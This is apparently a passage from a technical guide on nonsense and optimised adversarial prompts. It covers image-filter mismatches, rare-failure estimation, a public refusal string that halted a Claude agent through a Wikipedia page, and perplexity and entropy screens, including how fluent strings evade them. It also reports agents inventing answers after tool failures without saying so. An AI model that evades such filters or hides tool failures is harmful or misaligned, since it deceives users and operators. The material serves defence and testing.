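| Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator (September 2025) | Safety models check the prompt | Safety models check video frames, audio transcripts and descriptions of the scene |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (February 2026) | "Safety filtering", with no details | No details |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Text classifiers, then a safety reasoning model | The safety reasoning model checks the picture |
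| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Language-model policy checks, then a safety reasoning model | The safety reasoning model checks the picture |

The scene descriptions mentioned in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* are useful against nonsense prompts. If gibberish produces a bird, a description of the result should contain the plain word "bird", which even a blocklist can find. Millière suggested in 2022 that a service could do something similar by finding the words closest to the finished picture in the model's shared space of text and images, and applying the blocklist to those.

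OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for the mismatch between the filter and the generator. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and had an automated grader judge each picture ten times. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt filter or the image filter would have caught each picture that broke the rules. It repeated the test in thinking mode, where a reasoning model works on the request first, and ran the prompts more than once because few pictures broke the rules.

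| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77%) | 222 (48%) |
| Of these, missed by the prompt filter | 156 (23%) | 242 (52%) |
| Missed by both filters | 27 | 58 |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, almost a quarter of the forbidden pictures came from prompts that the prompt filter would have allowed. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the share for ordinary traffic could be quite different. OpenAI gives no separate figure for nonsense prompts.

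For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports only the combined result of all filters, so readers can't calculate how often the prompt filter alone was wrong. On a set of adversarial prompts, the two versions of the model would have shown users a forbidden picture in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The figures don't cover Images 2.6, which OpenAI introduced on 4 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

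### Does a language model in front of the generator solve the problem?

The results for Images 2.0 suggest that training a model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones reduces the problem, but the prompt filter is more likely to miss the harmful requests that remain. After OpenAI trained the model used in thinking mode this way, the share of forbidden pictures fell from 22.0% to 6.7%. The prompt filter missed over half of those that remained, probably because the model had already dealt with the obvious requests. Forbidden pictures that the prompt filter missed fell from 5.0% to 3.5% of all pictures, and the share that got past both filters hardly changed.

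The effect of an invented word depends on how the language model handles it. If the model recognises the fragments, it can restate the request as "a picture of birds", which a blocklist containing "birds" will stop. If it treats the word as a name and copies it into a longer description, a generator with its own text encoder still receives the word, and the filter and the generator still read it differently.

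The language model can also misread text that the old encoder would have handled well, such as a product name that is an under-trained token. Because optimised strings can change what a language model writes, an attacker could try to use one to make the model write the forbidden request in plain words. A filter should therefore check the rewritten prompt as well as the original. The rewritten prompt consists mostly of ordinary words, which filters handle best.

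Replacing the generator doesn't reliably disable old adversarial prompts either. The Alibaba team tested five newer generators with prompts that other researchers had optimised against early versions of Stable Diffusion, and used a model to label the pictures. One set of prompts for sexual images still produced flagged pictures in 45% to 60% of cases, and another did so in 1% to 26%. On four of the generators, the percentages for the first set are consistent with a sample of only 58 prompts, so the exact values are uncertain. Some of the prompts may also have worked because they contained readable words, which a prompt filter could catch.

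### Auditing the agreement

A defender can measure the mismatch on their own system without producing anything harmful. They first choose a harmless stand-in for the forbidden content, such as birds, and make a test copy of the prompt filter that forbids it. If the filter is a blocklist, an embedding comparison or a language model with written rules, this means changing a list or a sentence. A trained classifier has to be retrained on new examples, so an audit with birds tests the classifier's design more than the version in use.

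The filter must record its decision without enforcing it, so the defender can see what the generator draws even from prompts the filter would have blocked. The prompts should include plain requests for birds, invented words, near misses such as "a bird's-eye view" and unrelated subjects. Raters who don't know the prompts then mark which pictures contain a bird, as in the controlled test described earlier. If the service rewrites prompts, the log should include every version and show which one each filter checked.

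The following numbers are invented. Of 400 prompts, the filter blocked 100, and the generator drew birds for 120.

| | Generator drew a bird | Generator drew no bird |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked the prompt | 90 | 10 |
| Filter permitted the prompt | 30 | 270 |

The filter and the generator agreed on 90 + 270 = 360 of the 400 prompts, or 90%. Agreement by chance would be 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 60%, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.75. Despite this high agreement, the filter permitted 30 of the 120 prompts that produced birds, or 25%. It also blocked 10 of the 280 prompts that produced no bird, a false positive rate of 3.6%.

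Splitting the same invented results by type of prompt shows where the filter fails.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Birds drawn | Birds drawn from permitted prompts | Blocked with no bird drawn | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests for birds | 90 | 88 | 2 | 2 | 96% |
| Invented words | 40 | 28 | 25 | 0 | 38% |
| Near misses | 40 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 78% |
| Unrelated subjects | 230 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 99% |

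The filter missed 25 of the 28 invented words that produced birds. Using 10,000 unrelated prompts instead of 230 would have raised the overall agreement between the filter and the generator to about 99%, but the filter would still have missed the same 25 invented words.

Testing with harmless prompts can reveal little about whether a filter and a generator read prompts alike. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, used GPT-5.2 to check 7,200 prompts and later the pictures made from them. GPT-5.2 flagged no pictures and only two prompts, both of which turned out to be safe. The two checks agreed almost perfectly, but kappa would be 0, because checks that flag so little would agree just as often by chance. The results show that the filter caused few false positives in the study, but a security audit needs prompts that actually produce the forbidden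 content.

As in the earlier test, each prompt needs several pictures, and the defender has to decide how many must contain a bird before the prompt counts. If each prompt gets ten pictures and birds turn up by accident in 1% of pictures, requiring at least one picture with a bird would wrongly count almost 10% of unrelated prompts. Requiring at least two would wrongly count only 0.4% of them and still catch 99% of the words that produce a bird in half of their pictures.

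The results also depend on the generator. The Alibaba team's own prompts for sexual images led to flagged pictures in 31% of cases on one of the five generators and 77% on another. A filter that matches one generator well may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

A defender also can't use the bird results to estimate results for real forbidden content. The generator may draw such content less readily than birds because developers remove much of it from the training data, and the production filter has probably been trained more on forbidden content than on birds. The audit is better suited to comparing filters on the same prompts.

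The 30 prompts that the filter wrongly permitted may need different repairs. For the 25 invented words, the defender could try a filter that uses the generator's embeddings, or pass only rewritten text to the generator. If the two unrelated prompts produced harbour scenes with gulls, only a check of the finished picture would catch them, because the text doesn't mention a bird.

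## Estimating the risk from rare failures

An audit of 400 prompts can compare two filters, but it will almost never include a failure that occurs once in a million prompts. Daras and Dimakis argued that wildly unpredictable behaviour matters even if it is rare and needs odd inputs, "especially for some applications".

Their argument combines two risks that need different estimates. Defenders can measure how often people and programs trigger a failure by accident, which depends on how common the input is. But someone who knows a working string can send it as often as they like and share it with others, so its rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection. The risk from deliberate use depends more on how hard a string is to find, how reliably it works again and what it can do.

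### What a clean test shows

Suppose one in a million prompts makes a model fail. The probability that 10,000 randomly chosen prompts all pass is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 = 0.990

so the model passes the test 99% of the time. At ten million prompts a day, the same model fails about ten times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the general formula:

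expected failures = number of queries × probability of failure per query

The formula treats queries as independent and isn't meant for correlated or adversarial use. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The study compares a strict definition, which covers only harmful replies, with broader ones that also count gibberish and failures to refuse. A defender worried about a support tool breaking down needs a broad definition.

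An average of ten failures a day can also hide clusters. The failures may come from ten unrelated users every day, or from one faulty document that 300 customers open on the same day each month. A tester who samples on any other day would miss the faulty document.

To find out what a clean test rules out, the tester looks for the failure rate p at which n clean results in a row would still have a 5% chance:

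(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

| Clean random tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 133 | 75,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so the tester would need 4.7 million prompts to show a rate below one in a million. The prompts also have to be a random sample of what the system will receive, so testing a model on three million questions from a public benchmark reveals little about how it handles scanned invoices.

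A low failure rate on ordinary prompts doesn't limit what an attacker can find by searching. The strings that cause failures might together make up only one in 10³⁰ ordinary prompts. Honest users would almost certainly never send one, and random tests would almost certainly miss them all, but a search like Rando and Vaiter's could still find some.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from each test prompt. Instead of recording a pass or a failure, they measure the probability that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts would usually pass an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability shows how close the model is to failing. The method has three steps:

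1. Convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
3. Extend the line to the share 1/n to forecast the worst of n prompts in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases give 6.1 and 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of exp(−4.1), or about 1.7%, which is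 far higher than that of any prompt in the test.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that asked for instructions for dangerous substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

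Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence. When the researchers instead sampled replies and checked them for a keyword, the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, they sampled only 100 to 500 replies per prompt, which is enough to detect only fairly common behaviour.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the deployment prompts and that users don't adapt to the model. Nonsense prompts can easily break the first assumption, because a small test set may contain none of them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built such a case by telling a small model to keep a password secret and writing prompts that tried to extract it. Optimised strings made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. The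 forecast then tended to be too low.

They had designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found a slight tendency to overestimate, which is the safer error, but a defender can't rely on that.

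Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting formula wouldn't solve this, because no forecast from common inputs alone can work if a model's behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. They instead fine-tuned the model to make the forecast more accurate. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, but a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of only 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. A defender who doesn't want to retrain the model can test each type of odd input separately, using enough examples to make a forecast for each type.

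### Estimating a rate directly

Another approach makes the rare event more common and then corrects for it. This is importance sampling:

estimated rate = average of [ (original probability / altered probability) × failure ]

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 samples from an altered source and 10 of them fail. If each failing sample was 10,000 times less probable under the original source, the estimated failure rate for the original source is 10/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. Estimating that rate by ordinary sampling would take millions of samples.

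In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a very small model choose a particular next token. Some of the inputs were gibberish, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or a scream in random capitals. The true rates, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples for each type of input and model, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

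Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it has to find inputs that produce the token. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolating from it, which doesn't require finding such inputs. This method did worse overall, but in principle it can work when those inputs are too hard to find.

On the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search-based methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An estimate of zero is the most dangerous result because it looks like proof of safety. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated. The paper's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one in ten samples from each level reaches the next, the rate after six levels is one in a million. This method's estimates were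 closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more from token to token. The paper concludes that the choice of method depends on which error is more harmful, and that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks.

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of tokens leads to a failure. They are useful when a defender has a suspicious string that only occasionally causes a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this rate by pushing a model's internal activations towards harmful replies and correcting for the change. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, so it could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

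*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) used an altered copy of the model, trained for the purpose, to estimate failure rates as low as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. But the largest model tested had only 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) instead samples from the original model and shifts computation towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

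| Method | Source of the rare event | What the tester needs | Main weakness for nonsense prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Variation among prompts | An elicitation probability for every test prompt | The test set may lack the dangerous type of prompt |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Random inputs | The model's weights and an exact description of the inputs | The estimate is zero if the search finds nothing |
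| Parulekar and Liu | Random inputs | The model's internal activations | The distribution fitted to the activations may be wrong |
| Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Random choices while the model writes | The model's weights and one fixed prompt | The result says nothing about other prompts |

### Odd text that arrives by accident

Scanned documents are a source of gibberish. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of over three billion words of Polish text from before 1918. About 1.83% of the words in the scanned part looked damaged, compared with 0.26% in carefully transcribed texts, so the true rate of damage is about 1.57%, or almost five words on a 300-word page. In the worst document, 21% of the words looked damaged. Modern office documents probably scan much better than old books, but an assistant that processes thousands of pages a day will still receive a lot of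 nonsense.

Most nonsense input does harm in more ordinary ways than triggering strange behaviour. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) compares assistants that answer questions from scanned documents. Their accuracy on history books ranged from 8.6% to 83.5%, depending on which program had read the scans. The assistants presumably failed because the necessary words were missing or wrong. A defender who counts failures on damaged pages should therefore check whether the same page also fails with different damage, which would show that the exact string isn't the cause.

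Identifiers, such as product codes and usernames, can contain under-trained tokens. They are easier to deal with than scans because a company can list its own identifiers. If a catalogue has 50,000 product names, testing each one once, for example by asking the model to repeat it, is better than estimating a failure rate from a sample. The company can then test new names as it adds them.

Agents (models that use tools such as databases and web browsers to carry out tasks) also read text that no person has checked. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), when a tool returns malformed data or an error, the agent sometimes invents a specific answer without mentioning the problem. A survey in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found no widely used program for running models or routing requests to them that rewrites or labels a failed result before the model reads it.

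Warning an agent about tool failures may help a little. *When Tools Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that corrupts tool results. A prompt with such a warning raised Qwen3.6-27B's average success rate from 22% to 28%, but raised the rates of two other models by only one or two points. Many of the corruptions are wrong values in readable data, so the results don't show how often real gibberish would mislead an agent.

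### A string that became public

The best-documented case of a single nonsense-looking string in real use comes from a testing feature. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives developers a string that makes Claude refuse, so they can check that their software handles refusals. The string is a few capitalised words followed by a long run of random-looking characters. It also worked in other people's text. In the tests described in *Blocking Claude*, it ended conversations when Claude read it in a web page.

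*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) reports that someone posted the string on a Wikipedia talk page that a scheduled Claude agent read regularly. The agent stopped without an error message every time it fetched the page, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The account is self-reported, but the attack needed no technical skill. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists malware as another example of the string in use and reports that Anthropic had fixed the behaviour by May 2026.

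The incident shows why how often a string appears in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its deliberate use. Hardly anyone would have typed this string by chance, but once it was public, anyone who could edit a web page could stop any agent that read the page. Anthropic built this trigger on purpose, so the incident isn't evidence about strings that nobody planted.

Optimised strings have also worked against a real product. In 2024, researchers showed that an obfuscated prompt could make Mistral's chat assistant leak personal data from a conversation. Mistral then fixed the flaw.

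### Are readable attacks the bigger risk?

Attackers may not need gibberish. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests, while its single most likely reply was harmful for only 1.6%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 18% and 0.3%. On Phi-4, the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases of one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

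Another model judged the replies, and as in Rando and Vaiter's tests, even rare false alarms add up over so many attempts. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge seldom raised false alarms, at least with Olmo's replies. The results therefore support the sceptic. Repeating or rewording a request takes no expertise, while an optimised string takes a long search, usually stops working if one token changes and may not work on another model.

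How much this matters depends on whether the attacker needs to succeed once or many times. Someone who wants forbidden information needs only one good reply, and a readable request gets it with fewer queries. A nonsense string may be more efficient for an attacker who wants to make other people's assistants fail repeatedly. Suppose the string takes 34,000 evaluations to find, the average for Llama 2 in Rando and Vaiter's experiment, and then works every time. Counting those evaluations as queries, after about 35 successes it would have taken fewer queries than a readable request that works once in 1,000 attempts. Against a readable request that works 19% of the time, it would need about 8,000 successes.

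A nonsense string may fail if it is altered, but that does little to reduce the risk when software copies strings exactly. The risk is also little reduced if the string works on only one model but millions of people use that model. A nonsense string may also pass a prompt filter that would stop a readable request.

The sceptic is probably right about an ordinary chat service, where users see only their own responses, the provider replaces the model often and a filter checks the output. The reply to the sceptic is stronger for an agent that reads text from strangers and can act on it, because the attacker may get only one attempt per visit. It is also stronger for an open model that stays unchanged inside many products, because an attacker can search on their own computer without anyone noticing. An image service that relies only on its prompt filter is vulnerable to invented words, which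 need no search. The objection doesn't apply to accidental failures, because they need no attacker.

Neither a search nor a forecast covers the whole risk. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong inputs. A forecast depends on the test prompts being representative.

### A risk worksheet

The example is an invented support agent that reads customers' documents and can issue refunds of up to $50.

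| | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Inputs per day that may contain odd text, and failures in a random sample of them | 200,000 documents a day, with no failures in 30,000 tests |
| Search cost | Whether an attacker can get the model's weights, see its probabilities or make unlimited attempts | The model is open, so anyone can search offline |
| Repeatability | How often a known string works, and how long the operator needs to notice and stop it | It works in 18 of 20 trials, and the operator needs six hours |
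| Harm | The worst result of one failure before a person intervenes | A wrong refund of $50 |

For accidents, the 30,000 clean tests give an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 documents, or 20 a day. At that rate, the loss would be at most $1,000 a day, even if every failure led to a full refund.

For deliberate attacks, the operator should assume an attacker will find a string that works, unless the search is clearly too expensive. If the attacker can submit 1,000 documents an hour, the string works 90% of the time, and each refund is $50, the loss over six hours is 6 × 1,000 × 0.9 × $50, or $270,000. Limiting the agent to 20 refunds an hour would cap the loss at $6,000, whatever string the attacker uses.

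## Screening and altering nonsense inputs

A cap on refunds limits the damage from any string, but an operator would also like to stop such strings before they take effect. The operator can screen out inputs that look like gibberish, or alter inputs before the model reads them so that a fragile string no longer works.

Most screens use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested such screens on readable harmful requests to which an automated search had added a string of nonsense. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 of these prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2, and every prompt that could have worked was above 200. The filter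 of Jain and colleagues missed at most 1% of the attacks on each of five open models. Perplexity screens therefore caught these strings very well, but the number of harmless prompts they also rejected was a harder problem.

### Setting up a perplexity screen

The operator first chooses a model to score inputs. A text service can use the deployed model itself with little extra computation, because that model already computes token probabilities. An image service whose text encoder doesn't predict tokens needs a separate language model. The scoring model can differ from the one under attack. Alon and Kamfonas, for example, searched for their strings on Vicuna and scored them with GPT-2. But *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, so a new scoring model needs a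 new threshold.

Next, the operator scores a large sample of ordinary traffic, sorted by language and type of text, and sets a threshold. A threshold based on one kind of text can work poorly on another. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so none of those requests set off the filter. But the filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and 11% with Vicuna as the scoring model.

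Setting the threshold at the highest score in a sample is risky even when the sample is representative. A new prompt has a 1 in (n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all n prompts in the sample. With a sample of 1,000, about 10,000 of every ten million prompts would be false positives. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used this kind of threshold, the lowest that let all of its original prompts through. It's better to choose an acceptable false positive rate and collect enough prompts to measure it. At a rate of 0.025%, for example, a sample of 100,000 would have 25 prompts above the threshold, enough for a rough estimate.

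Finally, the operator splits each prompt into short windows, scores each one, and treats the prompt as suspicious if any window scores above the threshold for windows.

### A worked example

Cherepanova and Zou found that the smaller Llama 2 model gave natural prompts an average log perplexity of 4.10, compared with 11.73 for optimised strings and 11.56 for random tokens. They label these figures "perplexity", but the figures must be logarithms, because a true perplexity of 11.56 would mean that the model could narrow each random token down to about 12 candidates, which is impossible.

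The natural prompts have a spread of 1.12 and the optimised strings one of 0.60. Cherepanova and Zou don't define the spread for perplexity, so the example assumes that it is the standard deviation between prompts and that the scores follow a normal curve. A threshold of 8 is then

(8 − 4.10) / 1.12 = 3.48

standard deviations above the natural average. About 0.025% of natural prompts score higher than that, or 2,500 of ten million. The optimised strings average more than six of their own standard deviations above the threshold, so the screen should catch nearly all of them. Suppose the ten million prompts arrive along with 100 hostile ones, and the screen catches 99. The share of rejections that are correct is

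99 / (99 + 2,500) = 3.8%

The screen would reject about 25 harmless prompts for every hostile one, even though its false positive rate is lower than that of most filters. At the 6.3% rate that Jain and colleagues measured, the ratio would be over 6,000 to one.

The same numbers explain why windows are necessary. Suppose an attacker puts 20 optimised tokens into a prompt with 180 ordinary ones. The average for the whole prompt is

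(20 × 11.73 + 180 × 4.10) / 200 = 4.9

which is far below 8. About a quarter of natural prompts would score higher. A window that contains only optimised tokens still averages about 11.7, so the screen catches it.

The size and position of the windows also affect detection. If the operator cuts the prompt into separate blocks of 20 tokens, a 20-token string may fall half in one block and half in the next, so that each block averages 7.9 and passes. Blocks of 10 avoid this because a 20-token string always fills at least one of them. Overlapping windows also work, but the operator has to score more of them.

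Each window is another chance for a false positive. If 0.1% of ordinary windows exceed the threshold, a harmless prompt with 20 windows has about a 2% chance of rejection. Getting back to 0.025% per prompt requires a threshold that only about one in 80,000 ordinary windows exceeds. Scores also vary more for short windows than for whole prompts, since a single surname or part number can dominate ten tokens. In tests by Jain and colleagues, ten-token windows raised the average false positive rate from 6.3% to 8.9%, and to 16% on one of the five models.

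### Why real traffic is worse than a normal curve

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how a typing error can raise perplexity. With GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas found that 997 was the best simple threshold for GPT-2 on their data, so a filter using that threshold would reject the sentence because of one extra letter.

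Alon and Kamfonas examined about 175,000 harmless prompts from public collections and found that some scored ten times as high as the attacks. High scores were most common among single words and short phrases, particularly those with misspellings, program code, mathematics, unusual symbols or words from other languages. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", got no score because GPT-2 had no earlier token from which to predict them. Since these messages make sense as replies, a screen should score a message together with the conversation before it, or exempt very short ones.

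The natural prompts in the worked example were probably much more uniform than real traffic, since Cherepanova and Zou describe them as "Repeat this sentence" followed by the target text. Suppose that 99% of an operator's prompts follow the curve from the example, and the other 1% consist of code, product data and a language that the scoring model handles poorly. If the smaller group has the same spread but an average of 7, the threshold of 8 rejects 18.6% of it. That adds 18,600 false positives to about 2,500 from everyone else, so 1% of the traffic causes 88% of the wrong rejections. The overall false positive rate would be only 0.2%, and an operator who checked only that rate would not notice that one group of customers loses almost a fifth of its messages.

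Neither Alon and Kamfonas nor Jain and colleagues break down their false positives by language, so operators have to measure this on their own traffic. The error could go in either direction. A model trained on little text in a language will assign its words low probability, which raises the score. But if the tokeniser cuts an unfamiliar script into very small pieces, many of them may be easy to predict, so the average score per token could be low and nonsense in that script might pass. A separate threshold for each language helps with both problems, provided the operator can identify the language of a short message.

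Alon and Kamfonas reduced false positives by also considering a prompt's length. They trained a classifier (a set of decision trees) on two numbers, the perplexity and the number of tokens. The classifier could learn that high perplexity is normal in a short prompt but suspicious in a long one. They measured the results with the F2 score, which penalises a missed attack more than a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

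The classifier scored 99.1% on machine-made attacks, compared with 91.6% for a simple threshold of 1,000 and 87.0% for one of 400. The paper's text doesn't give a false positive rate, but we can estimate it from the score's formula. The classifier caught 355 attacks and missed 4, so a score of 99.1% means it raised at most one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. If the threshold of 400 caught nearly every attack, its score implies about 250 false alarms, or 1% of the harmless prompts.

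That is a big improvement, but it depends on the attacks being long. The attacks in this test were long because each began with a complete request. A classifier that has learned to excuse short, odd prompts might let through a shorter nonsense prompt, such as the two-word bird string from DALL-E 2. The harmless prompts in the test came from public collections, and Alon and Kamfonas say data closer to real use would be better.

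### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a more realistic use of the method. An assistant based on Google's Gemini 1.5 read emails, some of which contained an attacker's hidden instructions. The screen scored only the email, the part an outsider controls. The table shows the screen's results for attacks that contained gibberish, along with results from the earlier tests. The rows come from different attacks and harmless texts, so they aren't a ranking.

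| Screen | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | 99–100% | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, windows of 10 tokens | 100% | 8.9% |
| Alon and Kamfonas, perplexity and length | 99% | At most about 1 in 26,000 (estimated from the F2 score) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, attacks developed on another model | 90% | 0.56% |
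| Gemini report, windows of 20 tokens | 81% | 0% |
| The same, with a lower threshold | 90.5% | 0.5% |

The Gemini figures may come from small samples. Rates of 81.0% and 90.5% match 17 and 19 out of 21 attacks, and 0.562% matches one email in 178. If only 178 emails were tested, finding no false positives would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that a single threshold may not suit every topic.

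Attackers can also make their search favour strings with low perplexity. When Jain and colleagues did this, almost all the resulting strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Changing the length of the strings raised that to about a third. In 2023, making the strings more natural also made them much less effective, and Jain and colleagues asked whether better search methods would change that. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that optimised strings can now stay fluent, which weakens both kinds of filter.

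Their own detector uses entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. The detector takes the operator's own instructions to the model as a baseline and expresses each later entropy as z, its distance above or below that baseline. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + z)

If the values of z are 0.2, −0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.8, the totals are 0.2, 0, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.3. One surprising word has little effect, but a run of them soon pushes the total above the threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this method on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to control for perplexity. On all six open models, the method had a better F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) than the best windowed perplexity filter. About 80% of its alarms occurred inside the added string, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity,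 so it also shows which part of the prompt to examine.

On the smaller Llama 2, the F1 score was 0.82. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a detector with this score could catch 70% of attacks with under 1% false positives, or 90% with about 30% false positives, so an operator can't choose a detector on the F1 score alone. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest a more modest use, as a fast check that decides which prompts go to a slower safety model. When most prompts were harmless, this cut calls to the safety model by 17% to 22% without making detection worse.

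Entropy has the same calibration problem as perplexity. One component of the system in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejects a prompt if the entropy, or the model's uncertainty, over the first token of its reply is too high. It needed a separate threshold for each of four sets of questions, from 1.62 for fact-checking to 2.04 for common-sense questions. These values are equivalent to choosing among about five and nearly eight equally likely tokens, respectively. A threshold tuned for fact-checking would wrongly reject many common-sense questions.

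Operators who don't want to build a screen can use a ready-made one. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* describes a gibberish scanner in LLM-Guard, a toolkit of trained filters. The scanner needs the same test on the operator's own traffic as any other screen.

None of these methods helps against attacks in ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent attacks. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. A perplexity filter detects unusual text, so operators shouldn't rely on it to detect harmful intent.

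### Other checks and alterations

Operators can screen inputs by methods other than perplexity, and can also alter an input without deciding whether it is hostile. The table gives each method's likely effect on fragile optimised strings, invented words made of meaningful parts (such as "uccoisegeljaros"), and legitimate requests.

| Method | Optimised string | Invented word | Legitimate requests |
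|---|---|---|---|
| Reject words not on a list | Usually rejected | Rejected | Loses names, product codes, misspellings and other languages |
| Flag under-trained tokens | Missed, unless it contains such tokens | Missed | Affects a few odd identifiers |
| Compare each word's embedding with forbidden concepts | Often missed | Possibly caught | More false positives as the list of concepts grows |
| Paraphrase the input | Usually destroyed | Copied, translated or dropped | Loses details and takes longer |
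| Split the text into other tokens | Weakened | Probably still works | Somewhat worse answers |
| Change tokens at random and take a vote | Usually broken | Probably still works | Several times the cost, and a crucial word may vanish |

### Checking words and tokens

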